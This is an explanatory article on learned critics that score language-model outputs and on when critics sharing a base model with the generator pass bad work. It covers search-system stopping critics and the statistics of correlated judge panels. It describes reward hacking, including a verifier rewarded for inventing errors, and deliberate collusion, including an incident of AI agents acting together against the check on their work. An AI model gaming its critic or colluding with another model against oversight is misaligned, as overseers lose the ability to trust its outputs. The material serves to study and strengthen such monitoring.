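# Learned critics that score model outputs, and the risk of collusion when critic and generator are alike

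## What a learned critic is, and the ways it can resemble the model it judges

A learned critic is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another model, the generator, or judges it in words. Both are usually large language models, which are programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using numerical weights learned from very large collections of text. A critic's score can determine which answer a user sees or serve as the reward from which a generator learns. In some search systems, it also determines whether the software splits or rewrites the user's question into further queries, a step called query fan-out.

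A critic is useful only to the extent that it catches the generator's errors, and it may miss them when the two models are alike. Developers often build both from the same model, and even competing companies train their models on much of the same text. Collusion, in the broad sense used here, means that the critic and generator settle into a pattern in which the critic passes bad work, with or without intent on either side.

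### Kinds of critic

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A generator trained this way is called the policy. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop in which the policy generates answers, other models assess them, and training adjusts the policy's weights based on those assessments.

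The simplest critic to set up is a judge, a language model given written instructions (a prompt) to grade an answer or compare two. A reward model takes more work. Developers collect preference data, typically pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, and train a model to output a single number that is higher for the preferred answer. They then use that number as the reward for training the generator, called the policy. Besta and colleagues note that the reward model stays frozen while the policy learns, so the scoring standard doesn't change during training.

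A value function is a forecast of future reward from a partial output. When the reward arrives only at the end of an answer, the value at token *t* is

V(x, y₍<t₎) = E[ R(x, y) | x, y₍<t₎ ]

where x is the question, y₍<t₎ the part of the answer written before token *t*, and R(x, y) the reward for the finished answer y. The expectation runs over all the ways in which the current policy might continue. As the policy changes, so do its likely continuations, and developers therefore keep retraining the value function alongside it. Writers on reinforcement learning often reserve the word "critic" for the value function; here it covers every learned model that scores a generator's output.

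Suppose a user asks how many moons Mars has, and the generator replies, "Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos. Deimos is the larger." The second sentence is false, since Phobos is larger. The scores below are invented to show the form of each critic's output.

| Critic | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Question, full answer, instruction to grade accuracy out of 10 | "The count is right, but Phobos is the larger moon. 6" |
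| Reward model | Question, full answer | 1.3 |
| Value function | Question, first sentence only | 1.9 |
| Value function | Question, full answer | 1.3 |

The reward model's score of 1.3 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers. The first sentence alone, for example, might score 2.1. The value function's forecast after that sentence is slightly lower, at 1.9, because the policy may go on to add a mistake. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes an early working example, which paired a generator with a "verifier" of the same size. One version of the verifier predicted after every token whether the solution would turn out correct, and another did so only after the last token.

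Some tasks need no critic, because a test suite can run a program and a few lines of code can compare a number with an answer key. In the Mars example, a check for the word "two" would be easy to run, though it would also pass the false second sentence. Most tasks have no such check. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, separates easy-to-verify tasks from hard-to-verify ones, for which developers have traditionally relied on extensive human annotation. Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language are a clear example of a hard-to-verify task. As Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a correct final answer does not guarantee correct reasoning, and many theorems have no numerical answer to compare. Experts can grade proofs, but they take longer as the problems get harder and the errors subtler. There can also be too much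 for people to read. For its hardest problems, the DeepSeekMath-V2 system started with 64 candidate proofs and 64 written assessments of each, or 4,096 assessments of a single problem before any revision.

The categories overlap in practice. The verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 writes out the flaws it finds, as a judge would, then gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, which serves as the generator's reward. A judge can also supply rewards without a separate reward model. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) adds a related category, the evaluation metric, which researchers use to measure a finished system. Reward models and metrics both take in generated text and return a score for its quality, yet fewer than 10% of the papers cited in each field came from the other. Reward-model researchers can therefore overlook useful metrics. On a reward-model benchmark of difficult translations,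 Gehrmann ran a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, and it beat the much larger GPT-4o on translations from English into German and Chinese, but not on translations from those languages into English.

### Levels of sharing

Two models can resemble each other in very different ways. The closest arrangement is when one model produces an answer and then grades it in the same pass, with its reasoning still in its context window, the text it takes into account as it writes. When Shao and colleagues tried this with proofs, the generator tended to call its proof correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws.

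In a slightly less similar arrangement, the critic and generator share the same weights but get different prompts, one asking for an answer and the other for a grade. *DeepSeek-V4* describes using the policy itself as the reward model for hard-to-verify tasks, with reinforcement learning improving its answering and judging together. DeepSeek says this makes scoring robust and greatly reduces the need for human annotation. Besta and colleagues describe an older, partial version in which the policy and value function share all their weights except a small final component. This saves memory, but the two training objectives can pull the shared weights in different directions.

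The generator and critic can also be two fine-tunes of one base model. A base model is the product of the first and longest stage of training, and a fine-tune is a copy that developers have trained further. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the open model Qwen3-8B as the base for both roles. The generator and verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 are even more closely related, because the generator starts each round from the verifier's saved weights, and from the second round on the verifier starts from a model that can both generate and verify.

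Further training does not remove everything a critic shares with a generator built from the same base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, starting from different base models. When they scored one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". The paper traces this difference to the base models' own word probabilities. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models tended to favour text from their own base model whichever preference data they were trained on, though the source of that data also had an effect.

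A model family is a looser grouping, such as the successive versions and sizes of GPT. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a common architectural blueprint and substantially overlapping training data. Members need not share weights, and models of different sizes often cannot. The resemblance still shows in scores. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges gave extra support to candidates from their own family, even though no judge graded its own output.

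A model's architecture is only the layout of its layers and connections, without the numbers, called weights, that training sets. Two models can have the same architecture and nothing else in common. Some models in PolyPythia, a suite of small research models, come close to this. They share an architecture but differ in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the PolyPythia models released as differing only in starting weights had the same starting weights, and had to retrain two models to make the comparison.

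Their study of subliminal learning varies these properties separately. A "teacher" model fine-tuned to favour an animal writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" trained on those numbers comes to favour the same animal. When teacher and student came from the same model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control student in 97% of runs. The share fell to 19% when they differed in starting weights and data order, and to 14% when they differed in architecture. In the runs that exceeded every control, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points for the same model, 0.8 for different weights and data order, and 2.5 for different architectures. Relatedness therefore made a large difference, but no single shared property was necessary. When students learned from the teacher's full set of token probabilities, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.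 Most of the detailed experiments used small models, and all of them tracked the transfer of simple preferences, so they do not establish how related critics score answers.

In the loosest case, the critic and generator share no weights but have learned from the same data or labels. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three competing companies, on 568 questions with known outcomes. The models' errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar human-feedback training and similar design as causes, but does not separate their effects. Synthetic data can also create overlap. If a model writes training examples for a generator and later judges it, the model may reward habits that the generator picked up from those examples. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage.

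Writers often use "same architecture" loosely for several of these levels. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* describes its three models as having different architectures, but then lists architectural similarity as a possible cause of their agreement because all three are transformers, the standard design for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) estimated separate effects for "same company" and "same architecture" across 349 open models. "Same architecture" can cover both fine-tunes of one base model and models trained separately on one design. Sometimes outsiders cannot tell the level at all. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, and they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. The later sections therefore name the level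 each study tested.

### Three meanings of collusion

In its weakest sense, collusion is only shared error. The two models have not adapted to each other, but they make the same factual mistakes or miss the same kinds of flaw, so the critic approves errors it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The average was 60% on one leaderboard, against 33% for random guessing, and 42% on another, against 13%. Adding critics does not necessarily help, because averaging does not remove the error they all share, called common-mode error. A panel with such error has fewer effective votes than members, where effective votes are the number of independent critics that would carry as much information.

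Two biases come close to this meaning. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above an equally good output from another model. Affinity bias is its tendency to also favour models that make mistakes similar to its own. Because of this second bias, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that excluding the judge from the models it ranks is not enough.

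Collusion can also mean that optimisation has led a generator to exploit the critic's weaknesses. This is reward hacking, which raises the critic's score without raising the quality that the score was meant to measure. For example, if a reward model slightly favours long answers, a policy trained on its scores learns to pad, which raises the scores without helping readers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why good test results beforehand don't protect against this. Developers fit and test a reward model on one distribution of answers, but training then moves the policy towards a different distribution of high-scoring answers, where the reward model's earlier accuracy may not hold.

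Critics are also trained, so they too can hack their rewards. Shao and colleagues first rewarded their verifier with 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score for a proof and s is the expert's. A verifier that correctly gave a flawed proof 0.5 could therefore earn full reward while describing errors that did not exist. They added a second critic to check whether the reported errors were real, and the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by that critic, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Because the second critic's score had by then become part of the verifier's reward, this rise is weaker evidence than a new grading by experts would be.

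In its strongest sense, collusion is deliberate coordination between two models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the usual definition, secretive cooperation at the expense of someone else, and distinguishes explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, where they do not. It also warns that intent may be hard to ascribe to simple AI systems. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) counts only cases with communication, though the communication may be implicit. *PROVE* (2026) recounts an actual incident in July 2026 in which AI agents worked together against the check on their work.

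Telling the three apart requires an anchor, a measure of quality from outside the critic such as an answer key, a test suite or human labels. The anchor makes it possible to compute the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the critic passes. Shared error is present from the start, even when both models are frozen and have had no contact, and the critic passes mainly the wrong answers it would have given itself. With reward hacking, the critic's score rises while the anchor stays flat or falls, and the false-acceptance rate grows with further training or with the number of drafts from which the critic picks the best. Reward hacking needs no cooperation from the critic and can occur even when the critic is frozen and has nothing in common with the generator.

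Deliberate coordination should depend on the connection between the two models. The critic would identify a flaw when it examines the work alone but pass the same flaw when the work comes from its partner, and it would stop doing so once the experimenter blocks their messages or replaces the partner with an unfamiliar model. This pattern is not conclusive, because self-preference also makes a score depend on the author, and models can carry signals in the work itself, which blocking messages does not remove. Two models trained together might also learn to be lenient with each other because training rewarded it, so the pattern would depend on the partner even though optimisation had produced it. The causes can also compound, since training can easily exploit an error that both models already share.

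## How a critic's score decides whether a search system sends more queries

After each set of results, a search system has to answer, search again or report that it has found no answer. Some systems leave that choice to a learned critic. A critic that accepts a wrong answer can therefore stop the system from sending the queries that would have corrected it.

### Query fan-out

The simplest form of query fan-out splits a compound question into its parts. For example, according to Google Cloud's documentation, its business product Gemini Enterprise can break a question about the 2024 revenue of both Google Cloud and Google Ads into smaller queries. Other forms reword the whole question, or ask a follow-up question whose answer would help confirm the original answer.

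Some search systems send all their queries at once and combine the results. Others work in rounds, writing each query after reading earlier results, and these need a rule for when to stop. When Google launched AI Mode, its conversational search feature, across the United States in May 2025, it said that the feature breaks a question into subtopics and sends many queries at the same time, and that Deep Search, a more thorough version, can send hundreds. Google did not explain in those statements how either one decides to stop sending queries.

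### The loop in Google's patent

*Generating query variants using a trained generative model* (Alakuijala, Buck and colleagues, 2023) describes one possible rule. It is a Google patent, US11663201B2, filed in April 2018 and granted in May 2023. A patent records what a company has claimed as an invention, but it doesn't show whether the company uses it, and Google filed this one seven years before it launched AI Mode.

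The patent pairs a generator, which writes variants of the user's query, with a critic that it calls a control model. The loop runs as follows:

1. The control model receives the user's query and features of the search system's first response. It decides whether to ask for any variants. It might do so, for example, only when the search found no answer or an answer with a low score.
2. If it decides to go on, it gives the generator a summary of the search so far and a reward signal. The generator writes a variant, such as a rewording, a more general query or a follow-up question.
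3. The search system runs the variant and returns a response, which may be empty.
4. The software adds the variant and the response to the record of the search, and the control model scores the updated record.
5. The control model either returns to step 2 or stops. When it stops, the user might see the best response so far, or the best one that other responses confirmed.

In one example, a user asks whether Michelangelo painted the Mona Lisa, and the search system wrongly finds that he did. Before showing the user an answer, the software sends three follow-up queries, none of which returns an answer. The control model treats these failures as evidence against the original response, and the user sees "no". This method works only if follow-up queries fail more often for false answers than for true ones. A true answer about an obscure subject could also be rejected because its follow-up queries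 find nothing.

The generator first learns from pairs of queries that a user typed in succession, such as whether Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa and then who commissioned him to do so. In some versions, reinforcement learning then trains the generator and the control model together. The control model learns a Q-function, which is an estimate of the future reward from each choice it could make:

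Q(s, d) = E[ γᵏ R ]

Here s is the record of the search so far, d the decision to continue or stop, R the reward for the quality of the final answer and k the number of rounds before that answer. Sending another query earns no reward, and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later answers worth less. If γ is 0.9 and the current answer has an expected quality of 0.75, a perfect answer guaranteed after three more rounds would be worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, so the control model would stop. Some early stopping is therefore by design and would happen even if the critic made no mistakes.

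The control model also passes this Q-value to the generator as its reward, so the generator learns to write queries that raise the same critic's estimate that decides when the search ends. If the critic overrates a certain kind of result, training can steer the generator towards it, and the system will tend to stop when it appears. Only the final reward R can correct this error. R depends on answer quality, but the patent does not specify how to measure it.

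The two models are separate, and the patent doesn't require them to share weights or a base model. They share context, because the control model supplies the generator's summary of the search, and they also share a training signal. The patent reports no experiments on this design. It allows for versions without a control model, although one appears in all three of its independent claims, which define the invention without relying on other claims.

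### What the inventors tested

About a year before Google applied for the patent, seven of its eight inventors published an experiment on the simpler problem of rewriting a question and choosing among the answers. *Ask the Right Questions* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2017) called the method active question answering. The system always sent 20 rewrites of a question to BiDAF, a question-answering program that picks a short passage out of search results. A small selector network then acted as the critic and chose which answer the user would see, but it had no effect on whether the system searched further.

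The rewriter's reward came from an answer key. It was the F1 score, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. The selector was a different kind of network, trained afterwards to predict whether an answer would score above the average for its question. The test used SearchQA, a collection of more than 140,000 clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

| Method | F1 on the test set |
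|---|---|
| BiDAF with the original question | 34.6 |
| One rewrite, after reinforcement learning | 36.8 |
| 20 rewrites, taking BiDAF's most confident answer | 40.2 |
| 20 rewrites without reinforcement learning, with a trained selector | 42.9 |
| 20 rewrites after reinforcement learning, with a trained selector | 45.6 |

Most of the improvement came from having many answers and a trained selector, since rewrites without any reinforcement learning already reached 42.9. Always picking the best of the 20 answers would have given an F1 of nearly 58, about 12 points above the selector's score.

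Reinforcement learning also changed how the rewriter phrased queries. In the development data, 99.8% of its top rewrites began with "What is name". A clue about the count who wrote *War and Peace* and influenced Gandhi became "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" The rewriter also produced non-words such as "densey", which BiDAF could still use because it processes words partly as strings of characters. Buck and colleagues suggest that repeating a word made BiDAF more likely to match it in the search results. Because the reward came from an answer key, these odd queries led to better answers. If a learned critic had supplied the reward, the same training could just as easily have produced phrases that raised only the critic's score.

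Two of the inventors and others later turned to searches in which each query builds on the last. *Boosting Search Engines with Interactive Agents* (Adolphs, Boerschinger and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone asking who won season 2 of the "great british baking show". The first results concerned the American version of the programme. After the first and second refinements, the top results named John Whaite, who won a different series. Only the third refinement brought up the right winner, Joanne Wheatley. A critic that ended the search after either of the first two refinements would have returned a plausible wrong name. The researchers knew the correct answer when they generated this sequence as training data, so they could tell that the search should continue, but a critic in use doesn't have that information.

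The system has one safeguard against drift. It ranks documents with a passage scorer, a model that estimates how likely a document is to contain the answer, and the scorer always uses the user's original question. A document therefore can't rank highly just because it matches an off-topic refined query.

### Critics that judge whether the evidence is enough

Newer designs differ in what the critic reads and what it controls. CR-Planner uses one critic to choose the next sub-goal and another to choose the best way to carry it out. In Critic-R, the critic runs after retrieval and reads the search agent's reasoning. Other systems prompt a language model to read the collected evidence and judge whether it is enough to answer the question.

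*CANOPY* (Yun, Kim and Han, 2026) uses a critic of this last kind to search a collection of about 33 million texts, tables, images and videos. In each round, the system retrieves ten items, trims them to the relevant parts and adds these to its evidence. The critic compares the evidence with the original question. If something is missing, it names the missing fact and writes the next query. In the third round, the system answers from whatever it has, without calling the critic again. The same model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct in most experiments, acts as both the critic and the reader, which writes the answer.

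Searching again helped most with questions that require combining several facts. On HotpotQA, which consists of such questions, 49.6% of answers matched the answer key exactly, compared with 39.5% when the system searched only once. On OTT-QA, which mixes tables and text, the figures were 27.7% and 12.8%. The gain was only two points on Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough. A competing method that alternates reasoning and retrieval for up to three rounds reached 47.4% on HotpotQA and 24.3% on OTT-QA, which suggests that much of the gain came from the additional rounds. The single-search test removed both the critic and the additional rounds, so it does not show how often the critic stopped too early. Yun and colleagues describe the critic's verdict as a practical stopping criterion that does not guarantee complete evidence.

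In *Harness-Search* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the model that runs the search can only propose to stop, and a critic called the auditor can veto the proposal. The auditor tries to write an answer using only the documents that the system has kept. It checks whether they cover every part of the question, support each claim and fit together. If they don't, it identifies the gap, and the searching model has to change the direction of its search. The auditor, the searching model and a third component that manages the system's memory all use the same model, which was GPT-OSS-20B in the main experiments.

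Wang and colleagues tested the auditor on 830 difficult research questions from the benchmark BrowseComp-Plus. The final set of documents contained an average of 57.8% of the relevant ones with the auditor and 52.1% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 3.5 to 7.9 points, but it accounts only for the sampling of questions. Three complete runs with different random seeds gave 55.0%, 57.8% and 61.5%, a spread about as wide as the auditor's effect. A single agent given instructions for all three roles reached 55.4%, so most of the benefit did not require separating the auditor from the searcher.

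In 1,277 of the auditor's rejections, the system had already retrieved every document that directly supported the answer. Some of those rejections may still have been justified, because the auditor sees only the documents the system has kept. In another 1,667 rejections, at least one supporting document was missing. Further searching found a missing document in 347 of those cases, about one in five. These counts leave out cases in which the auditor accepted incomplete evidence, so they can't be used to calculate a false-acceptance rate.

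### A logical test for sufficiency

*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) presents a system called Certify that replaces the critic's overall verdict with a logical test. A language model first breaks the question into requirements. For example, to find out which of two films came out first, the system needs both release dates. An overall judgment of the evidence can overlook that one date is missing when the passages mention both films and seem relevant.

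Certify searches for each requirement separately, and a model checks whether a passage states the required fact. A further check tests whether the passage is about the right person or thing. The program then applies rules of the form "if these facts are established, so is this one" until nothing new follows, a procedure called Horn closure. In the film example, a single rule yields an answer only when both dates are established. The system gives an answer if the procedure reaches one, and otherwise declines and reports what is missing.

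The decision to stop needs no model call, but the rest of the process needs many. Certify made an average of 17 model calls per question on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 22 on MuSiQue, two sets of questions that each require several facts. CANOPY averaged about three on its own benchmarks.

Zhang and Sun paired each test question with an unanswerable "twin", made by deleting the passages that stated a fact needed for the answer. A reliable system should decline to answer the twin. Certify answered 8.2% of the twins on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 7.6% on MuSiQue. Without the check on each passage's subject, those rates rose to 20.6% and 13.2%. Certify answered only 44.3% of the answerable questions on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 22.8% on MuSiQue.

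The logic is only as reliable as the facts a model gives it. In the main experiments, one model, Qwen3-8B, broke up the questions, matched passages to requirements and wrote the answers. Zhang and Sun checked the matches with Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, which found a wrong match in 77% of the twins that Certify answered on 2WikiMultiHopQA and in 52% on MuSiQue. Certify removes the learned critic from the final decision, but a misreading by the shared model can still lead to a false acceptance.

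### How a worse critic can look better

An invented example shows why operators might miss such failures. Suppose a system's first answer is right for 700 of every 1,000 questions. The critic passes 95% of the right answers and sends everything it rejects for one more round of searching. That round corrects half of the rejected wrong answers and harms none of the right ones. The table compares two critics that differ only in their false-acceptance rate.

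| Per 1,000 questions | 10% false acceptance | 50% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted at once | 665 | 665 |
| Wrong answers accepted at once | 30 | 150 |
| Answers sent for another round | 305 | 185 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 135 | 75 |
| Wrong answers at the end | 165 | 225 |

The critic with 50% false acceptance accepts 81.5% of answers immediately, compared with 69.5% for the stricter critic, and sends 39% fewer questions for another round. However, 22.5% of the system's final answers are wrong with this critic, compared with 16.5% with the stricter one. Someone who monitors only acceptance rates and the number of searches would miss the increase in errors.

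In general, the share of answers that are wrong at the end is

(1 − p) × (1 − r(1 − f))

where p is the share of first answers that are right, r the share of rejected wrong answers that another round repairs, and f the false-acceptance rate. The cost of leniency therefore depends on how much further searching can achieve. If another round repaired only a fifth of the rejected wrong answers, the final error rates would be 24.6% and 27.0%. That figure is close to the share of cases in which Harness-Search found a missing document, though finding a document is not the same as correcting an answer. The lenient critic would still save as many searches, for a smaller loss of accuracy.

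Allowing more rounds widens the gap, because extra searching can correct only the errors that the critic rejects. Suppose the system continues until the critic accepts an answer, each round again repairs half of the rejected wrong answers, and repaired answers stay right. If each critic passes new wrong answers at its usual rate, the stricter critic leaves about 5.5% of answers wrong and the lenient one leaves 20%.

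If the critic and generator share a base model, this kind of leniency could arise only because they make the same errors. The critic might misread a passage just as the generator did and end the search. To distinguish such leniency from a real improvement, the operator would need a check, such as a sample of questions with known answers.

### Evidence on sharing a model

Zhang and Sun's twins offer some evidence on whether sharing has this effect, because some of the comparisons changed only the model that judged sufficiency. One pair of tests used the passages that Certify had collected, and another used S2G-RAG, a system whose judge identifies missing information after each search. In both pairs, Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and the judge was either Qwen3-8B or Gemini-2.5-Flash.

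| Source of evidence | Judge | Twins answered (2WikiMultiHopQA / MuSiQue) | Answerable questions answered (2WikiMultiHopQA / MuSiQue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify's passages | Qwen3-8B | 6.3% / 9.8% | 33.0% / 21.0% |
| Certify's passages | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.3% / 5.4% | 37.1% / 17.9% |
| S2G-RAG's searches | Qwen3-8B | 22.5% / 9.4% | 42.3% / 18.0% |
| S2G-RAG's searches | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 5.2% / 2.4% | 31.3% / 13.3% |

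The system answered fewer twins with the Gemini judge in every comparison. In three of the four, it also answered fewer of the answerable questions, so part of the change may come from the Gemini judge being stricter. In the fourth, which used Certify's passages on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the Gemini judge let through fewer twins and more answerable questions, which suggests it was better at telling the two apart. Gemini-2.5-Flash is also a stronger model than Qwen3-8B, so these results don't show how much of the difference comes from its greater ability and how much from its being unrelated to the generator. With S2G-RAG, the judge also directs later searches, so changing the judge also changes the evidence.

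The instructions had a larger effect than the choice of model. In another test, Zhang and Sun gave Qwen3-8B the same passages Certify had collected and the list of requirements, but with a different prompt. The system then answered 39.8% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA twins, against 6.3% with the sufficiency prompt. When the judge instead saw a table of the facts already matched to each requirement, the system answered 14.1%. A comparison between related and unrelated critics would therefore have to use the same prompt and form of evidence for both.

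Wang and colleagues also changed the models in *Harness-Search*, keeping GPT-OSS-20B as the searcher and trying Qwen3 models of several sizes as the auditor and memory manager. Using Qwen3-32B in both roles put the largest share of relevant documents, 66.6%, in the final set. For documents that directly supported the answer, the best combination kept GPT-OSS-20B as the auditor and used Qwen3-32B only for memory. An auditor unrelated to the searcher was therefore not consistently better, and Qwen3-32B differs from GPT-OSS-20B in size and ability as well as ancestry. Using one stronger model throughout, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, had a greater effect, with 82.3% of the relevant documents in the final set.

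*CANOPY*, *Harness-Search* and Certify all searched fixed collections of documents to answer questions with known answers, which let the researchers check the results. None of these experiments measured the effect of sharing in a live search service, where questions come without an answer key and the web changes between searches.

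## Why shared errors survive averaging: theory and measurements of judge panels

A developer who doubts a single critic can consult several, then average their scores or take a majority vote. Either method works well on errors that only one critic makes, but not on errors the critics share (common-mode error), and a generator that writes many drafts may produce one that triggers a shared error. The value of a panel therefore depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated.

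### Splitting a score into quality and error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, model a panel of J judges whose scores share a common scale. Judge j gives response a to prompt x the score

rⱼ(x, a) = q(x, a) + bⱼ(x) + eⱼ(x, a)

Here q is the true quality of the response. The offset bⱼ is the judge's leniency or harshness on that prompt and is the same for every response to it. The error eⱼ depends on the response and averages zero over the responses the generator might write. If a judge adds a point to every answer about astronomy, the ranking of those answers stays the same, so the point is part of bⱼ. A point added only to answers with a confident tone can change the ranking and belongs to eⱼ.

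Let ē be the average of the J errors. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The sum of the errors then contains J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by J divides its variance by J², which gives

Var(ē) = σ² (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

Independent judges would have a variance of σ²/J. The panel's number of effective votes, J_eff, is therefore the value for which σ²/J_eff equals Var(ē):

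J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where ten answers from one neighbourhood carry less information than ten from across the country. Nine judges count as nine votes if their correlation ρ is 0, and as one vote if ρ is 1. For any positive ρ, the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.25 a thousand judges count for less than four independent ones.

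The ceiling exists because each judge's error has a shared part, c, and a private part, uⱼ. Averaging J judges divides the variance of the private part by J but does not change the variance of c, the common-mode error.

### Why agreement does not establish accuracy

Operators often treat disagreement between judges as a warning sign. The usual measure is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's mean. A shared error moves every score and the mean by the same amount, so it has no effect on this distance. If the judges have the same offsets, the expected disagreement is

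E[D] = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1) / J

For judges of a given accuracy, a higher correlation ρ between their errors reduces disagreement but increases the variance of the panel's error. Closer agreement among such judges therefore means that averaging removes less of the error.

Three judges might all give an answer 8 out of 10 because it deserves an 8, or because it deserves a 5 and has a feature that all three overrate by 3 points. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, scores alone cannot distinguish such cases. If h is any function of the response that averages zero, adding h to the true quality q and subtracting it from every judge's error changes the panel's error but leaves every score, and thus every statistic computed from the scores, the same. Detecting common-mode error, the error that all the judges share, therefore requires an anchor or an assumption about how the errors behave.

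Logic can supply such an assumption. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, even if we don't know which. When two judges each accept both claims, they share an error, so the frequency of such cases is a lower bound on how often they accept the same false claim.

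The bound misses many shared errors. If both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, their verdicts look the same as those of two judges who are right, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that more unlabelled verdicts cannot distinguish the two cases. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, but the check could certify only 2% to 11% without labels.

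### How a search finds the panel's errors

In best-of-K selection, a generator writes K responses and the panel picks the one with the highest average score. The winner's score tends to exceed its quality, because an error that raises a response's score also raises its chance of winning. Afrin and Shihab bound the expected excess:

E[score − quality of the winner] ≤ b̄ + √(2v log K)

b̄ is the panel's average offset on the prompt, and log is the natural logarithm. The bound assumes that extreme values of ē are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v. If the errors are normal, v is Var(ē).

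The proof starts from the fact that, for any positive λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of λ times each error. Under the assumption about extremes, the expected value of that sum is at most K·exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ bounds the expected largest error by (log K)/λ + λv/2. This bound is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K).

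The table gives this term for judges whose individual errors have variance 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the 0.391 correlation in a panel of nine language models.

| Panel | v | Bound for K = 16 | Bound for K = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.35 | 3.33 |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.391 | 0.459 | 1.59 | 2.26 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.391 | 0.391 | 1.47 | 2.08 |
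| Nine independent judges | 0.111 | 0.78 | 1.11 |

Nine correlated judges choosing among 256 responses have almost the same bound as a single judge choosing among 16. So a developer who adds eight judges but also lets the generator write more responses may end up no better protected.

The winner may also be worse than another of the K responses. On average, its quality is at most 2√(2v log K) below that of the best one. The offset does not affect this bound because it is the same for every response.

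Actual errors are usually smaller than these upper limits. For 16 independent normal errors, the expected maximum is about 1.77 standard deviations, and the winner's error is often smaller than that because quality also affects which response wins. Afrin and Shihab ran the selection with small reward models as judges and 32 responses per prompt from each of two generators, and they estimated quality with a separate reward model. Going from one judge to four reduced the average excess from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other, in standardised units. The four judges provided only about 1.5 effective votes. The loss in quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

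In another of their tests, on school maths problems with an answer key, five judges together chose a correct response 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average. None of five alternatives to the plain average clearly improved on it. Only about 3% of the generator's responses were correct, so the test provides little evidence about stronger models.

The bound can fail if critics make rare but very large errors. Suppose a critic adds 10 points to the one response in 1,000 that contains a certain phrase, and is otherwise exact. The variance of its error is only about 0.1, and using that as v gives a bound of 1.2 for K = 1,000. But a set of 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of containing the phrase, so the expected largest error is about 6.3. If every judge on the panel has the same weakness, averaging doesn't reduce that figure. The bound also assumes that the generator's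 responses keep coming from a distribution on which the errors average zero, and training against the panel can break that assumption.

### Anchors have errors too

Measuring the panel's average error, ē, requires the true quality q, which researchers rarely know. They often substitute a stronger model's score, which is q plus that model's own error, η. Subtracting this score from each judge's score adds −η to every judge's measured error. If η has variance τ² and is independent of the judges' errors, the measured variance of the panel's average error is too high by τ². The disagreement between judges doesn't change, so researchers can't use it to distinguish the stronger model's error from an error the judges share.

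Afrin and Shihab correct for this with two anchors, whose errors are η₁ and η₂. They measure the panel's error against each anchor and take the covariance of the two measurements:

Cov(ē − η₁, ē − η₂) = Var(ē) − Cov(ē, η₁) − Cov(ē, η₂) + Cov(η₁, η₂)

The result equals Var(ē) if the last three terms are zero, which requires the anchors' errors to be uncorrelated with the judges' errors and with each other. In a simulation that met these conditions, the true variance was 0.625. The estimate from a single anchor rose from 0.62 to 1.63 as the researchers added noise, while the estimate from two anchors stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

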